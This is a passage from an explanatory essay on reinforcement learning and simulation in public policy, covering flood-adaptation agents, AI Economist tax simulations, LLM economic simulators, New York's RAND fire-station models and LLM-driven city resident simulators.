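In the middle climate scenario, the agent mostly chose soakaways, which let water drain into the ground, and planters that absorb it. Costa and colleagues report that its plan did 22 per cent better than building nothing and 408 per cent better than building at random. The second figure apparently means that random building cost about five times as much. A city would not seriously consider either baseline.

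Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past plans to choose the next one to try, is a better baseline, but it could handle only reduced versions of the problem. RL's costs were 0.6 to 1.7 per cent lower when choices were limited to five years and ten zones, and 2.7 to 3.1 per cent lower with ten years and all 29 zones. The advantage grew with the size of the problem, as the team expected, but was still small.

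The team also trained agents on one climate scenario and tested them on another. The scenarios were RCP2.6, RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, which range from mild to extreme warming.

| Climate assumed in training | Cost in mild climate (bn kroner) | Cost in middle climate (bn kroner) | Cost in extreme climate (bn kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.74 | 10.75 | 10.99 |
| Middle | 10.74 | 10.77 | 10.95 |
| Extreme | 11.02 | 11.07 | 11.30 |

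(Costa and colleagues print some totals ten times larger, but the separate costs add up to the amounts in the table.)

The agent trained for the extreme climate did worst in all three climates, including the extreme one, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that pessimistic assumptions lead to more resilient strategies. In an extreme climate, the best possible plan for that climate cannot cost more than a plan made for a milder one. Training must therefore have missed the best plan by at least 3 per cent, about as much as RL's largest lead over Bayesian optimisation.

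The Copenhagen agent also cannot learn which climate it is in. Its state lists the latest flood costs and the remaining effect of each measure, but not the year or a record of past rain. Without the year, the agent can't tell whether a new storage tank has two years or 70 to recover its cost. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning long term climate-resilient transport adaptation pathways* (January 2026), acknowledges that the method does not update beliefs about the climate over time. The method gains from spreading measures over the years and zones, but without these updates it lacks the main advantage of the Manhattan design.

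The reward can also penalise a measure that lowers the water just enough to reopen a blocked path, because Costa and colleagues value a cancelled trip at 80 per cent of the cost of making it in dry weather. A cancelled 20-minute walk therefore counts as about 16 minutes of lost time, but if flooding makes the same walk take 40 minutes, the delay counts as 20. It is unclear how often this affected the agent's choices, but it would be worth checking because delays make up more than half of the agent's total cost.

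### Why the problem suits RL, and its rivals

RL suits flood defence better than most planning problems. A sea wall can be described largely by its height, so the agent has few actions to compare. The benefits of a decision may arrive fifty years later, and RL is designed for delayed rewards. The sea also rises at the same rate whether or not the city builds a wall, so physical models can produce thousands of futures for training. Defences can shift property prices and investment, as *How an economic and financial perspective could guide transformational adaptation* points out, but the main uncertainty is physical.

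The same features make the problem suitable for simpler methods. Lickley, Lin and Jacoby applied dynamic programming to coastal protection in 2014. Penn State's *Coastal management model plays long game against rising tides* describes a newer version that revises its probabilities as tide-gauge data arrive. *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (Garner and Keller, 2017) instead tunes a rule for changing the defences based on observations of the sea. This method found better solutions than the traditional approach and needed less computation than optimising all the decisions over time. In 2026, *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe* compared walls, flood-proofing and retreat using multi-stage optimisation, without RL.

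Given its results in Rawat's simulations, dynamic programming is worth trying first for a single wall. The case for RL is stronger when a city must coordinate many zones and measures, or when the best decision depends on a long history of observations.

Researchers cannot properly test any of these methods in the field. A 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and a 47 per cent chance of not happening at all in 75 years, so a city could follow a poor policy until 2100 without finding out. Simulators can generate as many floods as researchers need, but the results then depend on how well the simulator represents floods that few people have seen.

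A low average cost can also hide a small chance of ruinous loss. Feng and colleagues report that RL reduced both the average cost and the risk of extreme losses, which is reassuring to the extent that their simulator is realistic.

### Whose damage counts, and when

In flood planning, the discount factor γ reflects a financial discount rate. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, $100 million of damage 75 years from now counts as $23 million today. At 5 per cent, it counts as $2.6 million. For an agent that acts every ten years, these rates give γ = 0.82 and γ = 0.61.

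Discounting also makes waiting look better. In the example with ten years of construction, waiting costs $108 million without discounting and the high wall costs $100 million. With a 2 per cent discount rate, waiting becomes the cheaper plan, at about $81 million, even if all the later costs fall in year 25. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much today's taxpayers owe to the people who will live behind the wall, so measurements of the sea cannot settle it. Costa and colleagues include the discount factor, γ, in their objective but do not give its value in their list of training settings.

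Valuing damage by property prices can favour neighbourhoods with expensive homes over those with more households. Suppose one neighbourhood has 500 homes worth $1 million each, another has 1,000 homes worth $200,000 each, and a flood would destroy a tenth of the value in either. Each neighbourhood's wall would cost $30 million, and would prevent $50 million of damage in the first and $20 million in the second. An agent that minimises total cost would build only the first wall, leaving twice as many households exposed as it protects.

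One remedy is to give more weight to losses suffered by poorer people. A New York study of property buyouts and building retrofits, listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, found that unweighted benefit-cost ratios were higher in richer areas. Weighting by income changed this pattern and could shift investment towards poorer areas. The result depended on how quickly an extra dollar was assumed to lose value as income rises. Assuming a faster decline increased the benefits for disadvantaged communities but reduced the total economic benefit.

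The Copenhagen team has started to consider outcomes other than money. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Integrate Subjective Wellbeing into Climate Adaptation* (2025) adds a model of how access to activities and destinations affects wellbeing. Costa (2025), in *Climate Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, compares economic plans with plans based on quality of life.

### Will a later government raise the wall?

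An adaptive plan saves money today by leaving work for later governments, which may have other priorities. In the example where the city can raise the wall at once, waiting costs $68 million on average. If there is more than about a 35 per cent chance that a future council will refuse to pay for the extra height, building the high wall now is cheaper. An agent trained on the assumption that its later decisions will be carried out ignores this risk and will wait too often.

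In Popular Science's *New York City isn’t ready for the catastrophic floods in its future*, Lin suggests building walls for near-term risks and raising them over time, but warns, "that has to be planned now". The city might need to pay for stronger foundations and keep land free beside the wall from the start, which would reduce the saving from delaying the extra height.

London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan already ties new defences to milestones in sea-level rise, as *Quantifying UK coastal flood exposure under future sea-level rise to 2300* describes. However, *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* (Valente and Pinho, 2025) found few cases in which authorities had built adaptive approaches into their coastal plans. A council can write a milestone into a budget, and residents can check it against a tide gauge. A neural network's advice would probably have to take a similar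 form before one government could hand it on to the next.

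## Tax rates in a simulated economy

Raising a tax can change how much people earn, so a government that wants to set good tax rates has to predict how taxpayers will respond. Economists often summarise the response in a single number. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) replaced that number with simulated workers, who learn by RL to do well under whatever taxes they face, while another agent learns to set the taxes. (Stephan Zheng, who led this project at the software company Salesforce, is not the Zheng of the Beijing project.) In a world with four workers, the learned taxes did 8 or 12 per cent better than a standard formula, depending on how the team measured welfare.

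### The formula to beat

A marginal tax rate is the share of the next dollar of income that a person pays in tax. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best marginal rate at each level of income:

τ = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

Here τ (tau) is the marginal rate at a given income. G is the value the government places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar shared equally among everyone. If G is 0.2, an extra dollar for them counts as 20 cents. The Pareto parameter, a, describes how quickly high incomes thin out, and is larger when few people earn much more than that income. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 per cent.

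With G = 0.2, a = 1.5 and e = 0.5, the best rate is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.75), or about 52 per cent. If e is 0.25, it is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.375), or about 68 per cent. Two governments with the same values and the same taxpayers could therefore set rates 16 points apart because they disagree about e, which is hard to measure.

The formula balances the money a higher rate raises against the work it discourages. Suppose 1,000 people earn more than $101,000, and the government raises the rate on income between $100,000 and $101,000 by a tenth of a percentage point. Each of them pays $1 more, which raises $1,000. With G = 0.2, the government counts their loss as $200, so the net gain is $800. With a = 1.5, about 15 people have incomes inside the band, and they now have slightly less reason to earn more. At a rate of 52 per cent and with e = 0.5, each of these 15 earns about $103 less and pays about $53 less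 tax, which costs the government $800 in total. The gain and the loss are equal, so 52 per cent is the best rate. With e = 0.25, the loss would be $400, and the government should raise the rate further.

This calculation treats each person's decision as separate from everyone else's. In a real economy, a builder who takes on less work also buys less timber, which lowers the income of people who sell it.

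### Four workers and a planner

Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small economy in which such effects can occur. Their Gather-Trade-Build world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers, or 40 by 40 squares with ten. Workers walk around, collect wood and stone, and trade them in an auction. A worker with one unit of each can build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. All these activities take effort. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. After each year, the government shares the tax revenue equally among the workers.

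Each worker learns to maximise a utility:

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the total effort so far, and η (eta) sets how quickly extra coins lose value as a worker gets richer. If η were 0.5, 21 more coins would be worth as much to a worker with 100 coins as 41 more would be to a worker with 400. Workers learn to specialise without being told to. Those with low building skill gather materials and sell them to the most skilled worker, who builds the houses.

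The planner observes market prices and each worker's coins and income, but not their skills. At the start of each tax year it sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 points from 0 to 100 per cent, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules.

The team tried two measures of welfare as the planner's reward. The utilitarian measure adds up the workers' utilities, weighting each in inverse proportion to the worker's coins, so a worker with 10 coins counts four times as much as one with 40. The other measure is equality multiplied by productivity:

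Welfare = [1 − Gini × N ÷ (N − 1)] × total coins

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, and N is the number of workers. The formula contains a strong judgement about who matters. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, equality is 0.67, the total is 100 and the score is 66.7. If the richest worker's coins rise from 40 to 60, equality falls to 0.56, the total rises to 120 and the score is still 66.7. Extra coins for the richest worker never change the score, because the product of equality and the total is a weighted sum of coins. With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to the score for the poorest worker, 1.33 for the second poorest, 0.67 for the third and nothing for the richest. The score also leaves out effort, so a tax schedule that exhausted the poorest worker for one more coin would raise it.

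### Training both sides at once

The workers and the planner all learn with PPO, and each side makes learning harder for the other. When the planner changes the tax rates, the workers' best strategy may change. The planner evaluates each schedule by the responses of workers who are still learning. Early in training, most of a worker's actions take effort and few earn coins, so workers may learn to do nothing. High taxes make this more likely, and once nobody works, the planner can't distinguish good schedules from bad ones.

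The team dealt with this partly through a curriculum, which starts with an easy problem and makes it harder. For the first 50 million steps, the workers paid no tax and the penalty for effort rose gradually. They then trained for another billion steps with taxes, while the team gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set.

The other part of the solution is a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a learned policy is. Entropy is zero if the planner always picks the same rate and highest if it picks every rate equally often. At first, a large bonus makes the planner set taxes almost at random, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules. The team then shrinks the bonus, and the planner starts to optimise. When they shrank it too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

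### How the learned taxes compared

Before using the full simulation, the team checked the method on a problem with a known answer. In this simpler economy, 100 workers each choose their hours once, and nobody's choice affects anyone else. The Saez formula assumes these conditions, and the planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives, with no significant difference in welfare. This is a good test of the learning method, but it can't show whether the wood-and-stone economy resembles a real one.

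In the main four-worker world, the learned taxes scored more than 8 per cent higher than the Saez schedule on utilitarian welfare and more than 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers on a similar map, the gains were about 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively.

The Saez schedule was a fair baseline, because the team chose the elasticity that made it perform best, about 3. When they estimated the elasticity the usual way, by comparing the workers' total income under different flat taxes, they got 0.87. With the values of G and a from the earlier example, the formula would set a rate of 38 per cent for e = 0.87 and 15 per cent for e = 3. The team attributes much of the mismatch between the two elasticities to trade. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled worker earned enough to pay it. But that worker then bought fewer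 materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less.

The simulated economy was also so small that a tax bracket could apply to a single worker, whereas a bracket in a real country can cover millions of people. The planner could therefore come close to setting a personal tax for the top earner, which may explain some of its advantage over the formula and why that advantage was smaller with ten workers.

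The learned schedule set its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates on either side. Zheng, Trott and colleagues say that they can't give an intuitive explanation for such schedules. The schedules also varied with the map. In one set of worlds, water divides the land and only the top half has both wood and stone. The rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins was lower than the rates on the poorest when the two most skilled workers lived in the top half, and higher when they did not. The team regards this as evidence that the planner adapts well, but a government would need to know which simulated world its country resembles before it could use a learned schedule.

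### Workers who learned to game the tax

High earners could not hide income in the simulation, but they reduced their tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins each year and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while a worker who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 40 and the other still pays 70, so uneven earnings increase the tax. This is consistent with the team's results, in which workers gamed the learned schedule but not a version of the US federal one, whose rates rise with income.

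The learned taxes lost more revenue as gaming increased, but they still raised the most overall. Nobody had programmed the workers to shift their income, and the Saez formula cannot represent this behavior because it covers a single period. Finding such loopholes before a tax becomes law may be the most practical use for such a simulation, because a government can check whether a loophole exists without trusting the rest of the model.

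### Paying people to play

In the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues also tested tax systems with human players. They recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group played four five-minute games with a different tax system in each. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

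The team had to simplify the game for human players. They removed trading, because no version of the trading screen was usable enough, and only building required effort. They replaced the planner, which could change taxes each year, with a fixed schedule they called "Camelback" after its two humps. They also divided the bracket thresholds by three, because people earned less than the trained agents.

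The Camelback schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and its only statistically significant lead was over no tax. It was significantly better than all three on utility weighted towards poorer players, which was measured in a second batch of games. The team excluded 14 of 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or idle players. They were probably right about many of these games, but taxes can also reduce output, so excluding games based on connection records would have been safer.

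Taxes learned from simulated workers also worked on people, which is encouraging. But the experiment did not test the main result. The formula did poorly in the simulation largely because of trade, and the participants couldn't trade. Some people also did things the simulated workers had not, such as blocking others from reaching wood and stone or trapping them in corners.

The team wrote that it did not endorse this version's tax schedule for the real economy. In 2022, Zheng, Trott and colleagues repeated that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world".

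### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new public policy, because people will change their behaviour in response to it. One example is tax gaming, in which people shift income between years to reduce their tax. This saves nothing under a flat tax, so nobody does it. An elasticity estimated from years of flat taxes would therefore not capture the income shifting that happens when a government introduces brackets with lower rates at the top.

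Zheng, Trott and colleagues say that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the workers adapt to each new tax. This is partly right, since the workers find behaviour that no past data contained, which a fixed elasticity cannot capture. But how strongly they respond depends on the range of skills, the disutility of effort and η, all of which the designers chose. The workers also cannot emigrate, retire, retrain or hide income.

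The team adjusted these settings until incomes under the US schedule roughly matched the US distribution in 2018. But matching incomes under one tax does not show how people would respond to another. Suppose a person earns $100,000 and keeps 80 cents of each dollar. A model with an elasticity of 0.25 can match this income exactly, and so can a model with an elasticity of 1 if it assumes the person is more skilled. If the government then raises the tax so that the person keeps only 50 cents, the first model predicts an income of about $89,000 and the second predicts $62,500.

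Every economic model has to assume something about preferences, including the one behind the Saez formula. The simulation allows for more kinds of response than the formula does, and its designers can add others, such as emigration or retirement. But they still need evidence about how strong each response is, as they would with the formula.

### A planner that sees nothing

The planner's network receives a lot of information about the economy. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the planner uses this information by replacing all of it with a fixed list of ones. This did not change the planner's performance across three training runs. Without the information, the planner can still learn from its reward which rates work well on average, but it can't adjust them to prices or incomes. A single fixed set of rates was apparently enough to match its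 original performance in this simulated economy.

The team then compared the AI Economist's planner with an epsilon-greedy bandit in three simulated worlds other than Gather-Trade-Build. The bandit usually picks the option with the best record so far and occasionally picks one at random.

| World | What the planner does | Score of AI Economist planner | Score of bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Taxes seven apple-pickers so that enough apples remain to regrow | 44.7 | 44.0 |
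| Clean Up | Pays seven agents to clean a river so that apples can grow | 43.9 | 38.2 |
| Escape Room | Pays some of five agents to hold a lever so that the rest can leave | 23.5 | 24.0 |

The planner's and the bandit's scores in Harvest and Escape Room are too close to tell apart, and in Harvest the bandit needed only about 60 per cent as much training. The planner was clearly better in Clean Up. Gasztowtt and colleagues say this is because it can adjust each of its three payments separately, while the bandit treats every combination of payments as a new option. This advantage should be larger with seven tax brackets, since no bandit could try 1.8 billion schedules one by one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a bandit would match the planner at setting income tax.

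The blinding result does more to weaken the case for a complicated planner, but it helps anyone who might want to use the results. A parliament can debate a fixed table of rates and print it in a law, which it could hardly do with a neural network that sets new rates every year.

Gasztowtt and colleagues were also promoting their own method, in which they prompted a language model to propose tax rates, gave it the results and prompted it again. In Harvest, this method reached a similar score with about 1/27 of the planner's training steps.

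### From wood and stone to census data

Several later projects use language models in place of trained workers. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each of 100 simulated workers an occupation, a short biography and a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data. Another language model set the taxes. The abstract reports better welfare than under the Saez schedule, but the detailed results show the opposite. With seven brackets, the language model's taxes raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US schedule, while the Saez taxes raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez taxes also did better with three brackets. However, the researchers found the Saez taxes by starting from the language model's taxes and improving them, so the comparison does not show how well the Saez formula would do on its own.

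Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, simulated 50 households for 120 months, again with language models as both taxpayers and government. Their planner scored higher than the Saez, US and no-tax systems on equality times productivity, mostly in the later years. The economy without taxes had the lowest productivity of the four, whereas in Gather-Trade-Build it always had the highest. The two teams measure productivity differently, one by average wealth and the other by total income, but a government using the two simulators to test whether a tax cut would help the economy grow could reach opposite conclusions.

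*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a more general testbed in which researchers can combine households, firms, banks and governments in different ways. It can simulate up to 100,000 people, and as the population grows, its patterns of spending, work, income and wealth move closer to those in a 2022 survey of US households. In the main experiments, however, the simulated households imitate what people in that survey did. The problem Lucas described therefore applies here too, because the survey records behaviour under the taxes of 2022.

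Mi and colleagues also found that RL worked best alongside established economic rules. The simulated economy lasted 5 years when three RL agents ran taxes, pensions and the central bank, and 7 years when three language models did. It lasted 79 years when the Saez formula set taxes and RL agents ran pensions and the central bank.

The largest claimed gain appears in Rawat's 2026 survey, which describes a method from some of the researchers behind EconGym. They tested it in TaxAI, a simulator also used in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025). In TaxAI, households can save but not borrow, and a government sets taxes on income, wealth and consumption. Output per person under the learned taxes was four times that under the Saez taxes and nineteen times that under the 2022 US schedule. The first comparison is unfair because the Saez formula maximises welfare, not output. The second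 is hard to believe as a forecast, because it implies that a country could raise its output per person from $80,000 to $1.5 million by changing its taxes. More likely, the agent found something that works only in the simulator, or the US schedule suits the simulated economy badly. Rawat's general warning that RL in economics relies on accurate simulators seems especially apt here.

None of the tests described for these systems compares a predicted response to a tax change with an observed one. LLM Economist and EconGym match the distribution of incomes or spending at one time, and TaxAgent compares tax systems only inside its own simulation. A direct test is possible because governments have changed tax rates many times, and economists have long used those changes to estimate elasticities. Researchers could fit a simulator to the years before a reform, give it the new rates, and compare its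 predictions with the incomes people later reported. The two simulators that disagree about whether taxes raise or lower productivity would be good ones to test first.

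## Simulating a whole city: New York's fire-station models and artificial residents

In the 1970s New York City closed fire stations based partly on computer models, and in the same decade fires destroyed large parts of the Bronx. People still disagree about how far the closures caused the destruction. The models did not use RL, but like the agents in Beijing and Manhattan, they scored public decisions by a number a computer could calculate, which in New York was how quickly a fire engine would arrive.

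### The square root of a fire district

In 1968 the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for military work, founded the New York City-RAND Institute. Green and Kolesar (2004) give an insider's history in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, as Peter Kolesar worked on the institute's fire project. Between 1963 and 1968, alarms nearly doubled, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while firefighting resources hardly grew. Some companies, each a crew with its engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, almost one an hour.

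The team began with a simulation of the whole fire service, because experiments with real dispatching would have been dangerous. Some of its members later treated the choice of how many companies to send to a new alarm as a Markov decision process, the framework behind RL. The department used such work only in simple forms, such as ranked lists of high-priority alarm boxes. The calculation that influenced it most was much plainer:

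average distance to a fire ≈ constant × √(area ÷ companies available)

If the number of available companies in a district falls from nine to four, the average trip gets 50 per cent longer. The team then timed real fire engines to convert distances into travel times. Some of the stopwatches were smashed against firehouse walls. From 1975, a siting model applied these results to a map of alarm boxes and stations, so officials could compare response times before and after a closing.

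The word "available" matters a great deal, because a company that is already at a fire can't answer the next alarm. Take two districts of equal size, with invented numbers:

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stationed there | 16 | 8 |
| Companies out at fires, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Increase in distance after one closing, counting all companies | 3% | 7% |
| Increase in distance after one closing, counting available companies | 10% | 8% |

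An official who counts all the companies, rather than only the available ones, will close one in the busy district instead of the quiet one. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) accounts for this by including the alarm rate and the time that companies spend on each alarm, and the city based some of its changes on that analysis. The later siting model calculated what Green and Kolesar call "static" response times. If these did not account for companies already at work, they would have understated the harm from closures in the busiest districts.

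The choice of objective also affects which districts are best protected. Minimising the average response time across all alarms protects the busy district, because most alarms come from there. Equalising response times between districts can take companies away from places where stations are close together, which in New York included poor neighbourhoods with many fires. In 1976 Kenneth Rider, a member of the team, published a model with an adjustable balance between these two aims. Fire chiefs could choose the balance, but either extreme could reasonably be called fair.

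### Why minutes stood in for lives

The city wanted fewer deaths and less damage, but neither is easy to use for choosing stations. In 1970, when deaths peaked, 245 fires killed 310 people. The city had about 375 companies, so there was less than one fatal fire per company, and it could take many years to detect how closing one company affected deaths. Many deaths also depend on factors a station's location can't change, such as how long a fire burns before someone reports it. Response time is easier to use because analysts can measure or estimate it for every alarm.

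It was also reasonable to expect a few minutes' difference in response time to matter, because most buildings could still be saved when the dispatcher sent help. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) studied 115,000 structural fires in the city from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent were already serious at that point, meaning that fire had destroyed more than 15 per cent of the building's contents. However, RAND published these initial findings after the city had made most of its closings.

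Response time also leaves out what firefighters can do once they arrive. In 1975 the department cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five, according to the trade magazine Fire Engineering (2012). An engine with four people gets to a fire as fast as one with five, so this cut would not have changed the response-time score.

### Who decided what

In November 1972 the city disbanded six fire companies and moved seven others. It also started initially sending fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor. In *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1975) put the savings at more than $5 million a year and said the changes distributed protection more fairly.

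A budget crisis followed, and by 1974 the mayor's office was asking for more closings. The department used the models to find those that would lengthen response times the least. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies.

Other counts differ. The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the models' most persistent critics, count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, counts 28 disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977. She is defending a relative, John O'Hagan, who ran the fire department for much of this time. Her count includes companies the city added in the late 1960s, which partly offset the later cuts, though the later cuts probably mattered more to Bronx residents in 1975.

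The budget determined how much the city had to save, and the models helped it choose where to cut. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that other considerations, "some overtly political", also affected the choice. The RAND team found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty all day, although alarms peaked in the evening. It proposed several alternatives that would match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. According to Wolfe, the department cut its workforce by 19 per cent during the crisis but its companies by only 7 per cent, so much of the reduction took place inside stations that stayed open.

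The analysis behind the closings also helped the city win in court when the union and affected neighbourhoods sued, according to Green and Kolesar. A judge may have good reason to prefer a documented method to a mayor's hunch, but residents who thought the method measured the wrong thing then had to dispute the work of professional modellers.

### Did the closings spread the fires?

The publisher Verso's introduction to Wallace and Wallace's *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) blames the fires "in large part" on cuts recommended by the RAND institute and the federal housing department. Fire Engineering summarises the Wallaces' main evidence as showing that the city generally removed fire companies from areas with many fires, and that fires then increased and spread to other neighbourhoods. Joe Flood made a similar case in *The Fires* (2010), arguing that the city closed companies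 in poor neighbourhoods because residents had too little political power to resist. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* repeats Flood's charges that the data were scarce and biased, and that the model ignored the river between Harlem and the South Bronx.

The square root formula shows how the delay caused by a closing could lead to further delay. In the busy district above, a closing leaves 15 companies, of which 10 are out at any time. If slower arrivals let fires grow, so that each alarm occupies companies for 10 per cent longer, 11 will be out and only four available. The average trip is then 22 per cent longer than before the closing, instead of 10 per cent. A model that holds the time spent on each fire constant leaves out this further delay.

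The defenders reply that the models measured travel well and that the fires have other explanations. The team's formula for travel time held up in other cities, and Wolfe reports that GPS data have since confirmed the work on response times. This answers the general charge of bad data well, though a formula that is right on average can still be wrong about a trip across a river. The defenders also point out that alarms nearly doubled in the five years before 1968, when the city had not yet closed anything on RAND's advice, and that middle-class residents had begun leaving the Bronx in the 1950s. Arson was another cause. In 1977 a fire chief estimated that it accounted for 25 to 40 per cent of structural fires, and Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* describes how it reached the Bronx neighbourhood of Morris Heights in 1972 and 1973.

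The Wallaces and members of the RAND team argued over the evidence in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. Wolfe cites figures from that journal showing 5.4 deaths per 1,000 structural fires from 1972 to 1978, down from 6.1 between 1958 and 1971. The Wallaces had projected 340 deaths for 1976, and 289 people died. These numbers count against the claim that slower engines made each fire deadlier. They are much weaker evidence on whether the closings led to more fires, because the death rate is measured per fire. If fires doubled and deaths rose by 80 per cent, deaths per fire would fall. Structural fires did increase, from about 48,000 in 1970 to about 57,000 in 1976, even as the city's population fell.

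The closings can't have started the fires, and the loss of a few dozen companies is unlikely to explain most of them. But the closings may well have made fires worse where companies were already struggling to keep up. Comparing neighbourhoods that lost companies with those that kept them can't show how much worse, because the city made its cuts where fires were already frequent and perhaps rising. A better comparison would match each neighbourhood that lost companies with one that kept them and where fires had been increasing at the same rate.

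### Forrester's city and Lee's requiem

The fire models covered one service, but Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to model a whole city in *Urban Dynamics* (1969). His model linked businesses, housing and workers through feedback and simulated 250 years. In the model, building cheap housing deepened a city's decline, while clearing slums to make room for employers helped it recover. Forrester based many of the relationships on his own judgement and on conversations, not on measurements of a particular city. People who lost their homes could also leave the city, and the model did not track them afterwards, so any later hardship did not affect the results.

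In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which criticized models of this kind for seven faults. He argued that they were meant to explain too much at once, were too coarse to help with real decisions, and needed enormous amounts of data. He also argued that they often behaved differently from what their builders claimed, were so complicated that one part could mask errors in another, were constrained by the mechanical limits of computers, and cost too much. One of his examples was San Francisco, which spent $500,000 on a model and then abandoned it.

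*Forty years after Lee's Requiem* (2014) still asked whether planners had got "beyond the seven sins". Coarse detail is much less of a problem now that a simulator can represent individual buildings and people, and computing is far cheaper. Data on where people go are easier to get, but data on why are still scarce. The charges of excessive ambition, hidden errors and misunderstood behaviour are as serious as ever, and probably more so when a neural network makes the decisions.

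*Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979) defended the correct use of Forrester's method and argued that urban models are useful if they keep to one sector. The fire models support this advice, since the department could understand, check and use them. But because they kept to one sector, they left out housing, arson and poverty, which critics and defenders of the closings have argued about ever since.

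### How to build a resident

Forrester's equations described whole groups of people. Agent-based models, which simulate each person separately, became the main alternative. In *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back to work such as Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which simple rules about neighbours were enough to produce segregation. They credit RAND with formally proposing the "artificial society" in 1991. Models like Schelling's were often deliberately simple and aimed to explain a pattern rather than predict what would happen in a particular city.

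*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also from Tsinghua University, replaced the simple rules with language models. Each resident has a fixed profile, including age, gender, education and personality, and a changing state that includes money, relationships and six emotions rated from 0 to 10. A memory stores events in order, along with the resident's reactions to them. The resident makes a plan to meet its most urgent need, such as food or company, and then acts on it.

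A hungry resident, for example, first decides to eat out, then chooses a type of place and a maximum distance. An ordinary formula, called a gravity model, then picks the restaurant:

probability of choosing a place = (attractiveness ÷ distance^β) ÷ (sum of the same ratio over all places)

With β = 2, a restaurant 1 km away attracts 80 per cent of the visits and an equally attractive one 2 km away attracts 20 per cent. With β = 1, the split is 67 to 33. The language model is not used in this last step, so a forecast of where people will shop depends partly on researchers' estimate of β, as it did long before language models existed.

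The simulation also uses formulas to set wages, prices and interest rates and to move the cars, as in the traffic simulators that engineers use to train traffic-signal controllers. The simulated economy includes taxes and savings but not unemployment or government purchases.

The team simulated more than 10,000 residents, each with about 500 interactions per day. About 466 of these are requests for information from the simulated map, and only nine are messages to other people. The policy experiments were smaller, with 1,000 residents in the one on hurricanes and 200 in the one on green travel. *OASIS* (2024) simulates up to a million social media users, and in *CitySim*, Bougie and Watanabe describe residents who plan their days around habits, obligations and personal values.

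### Five experiments and what they matched

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such simulators allow experiments that would be unethical or impossible with real people, and that researchers can repeat an experiment with a change at any step. A city could simulate a basic income or a hurricane warning many times before it affected anyone. These trials are useful only if the simulated residents respond as real ones would, and AgentSociety's five experiments vary in how well they test this.

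The experiment on basic income gave every resident $1,000 a month and compared the next 24 steps with a run without payments. Residents who were paid spent more and had lower scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues say these results resemble the effect of a real programme in Texas, and that this validates the simulation. They cite a cash trial whose researchers also reported its effects on health. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that $1,000 a month for three years reduced stress at first but did not improve mental health after the first year. If a simulated step is a month, a lasting fall in depression would contradict the trial. The trial also paid only 1,000 people on low incomes, while the simulator paid everybody, which could affect prices.

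The hurricane experiment is the most direct comparison between the simulation and real data. It covers nine days in Columbia, South Carolina, around the time of Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The simulated residents received weather reports, and the share who travelled fell from between 70 and 90 per cent to about 30 per cent before recovering. Visits recorded in real location data fell and recovered at about the same time.

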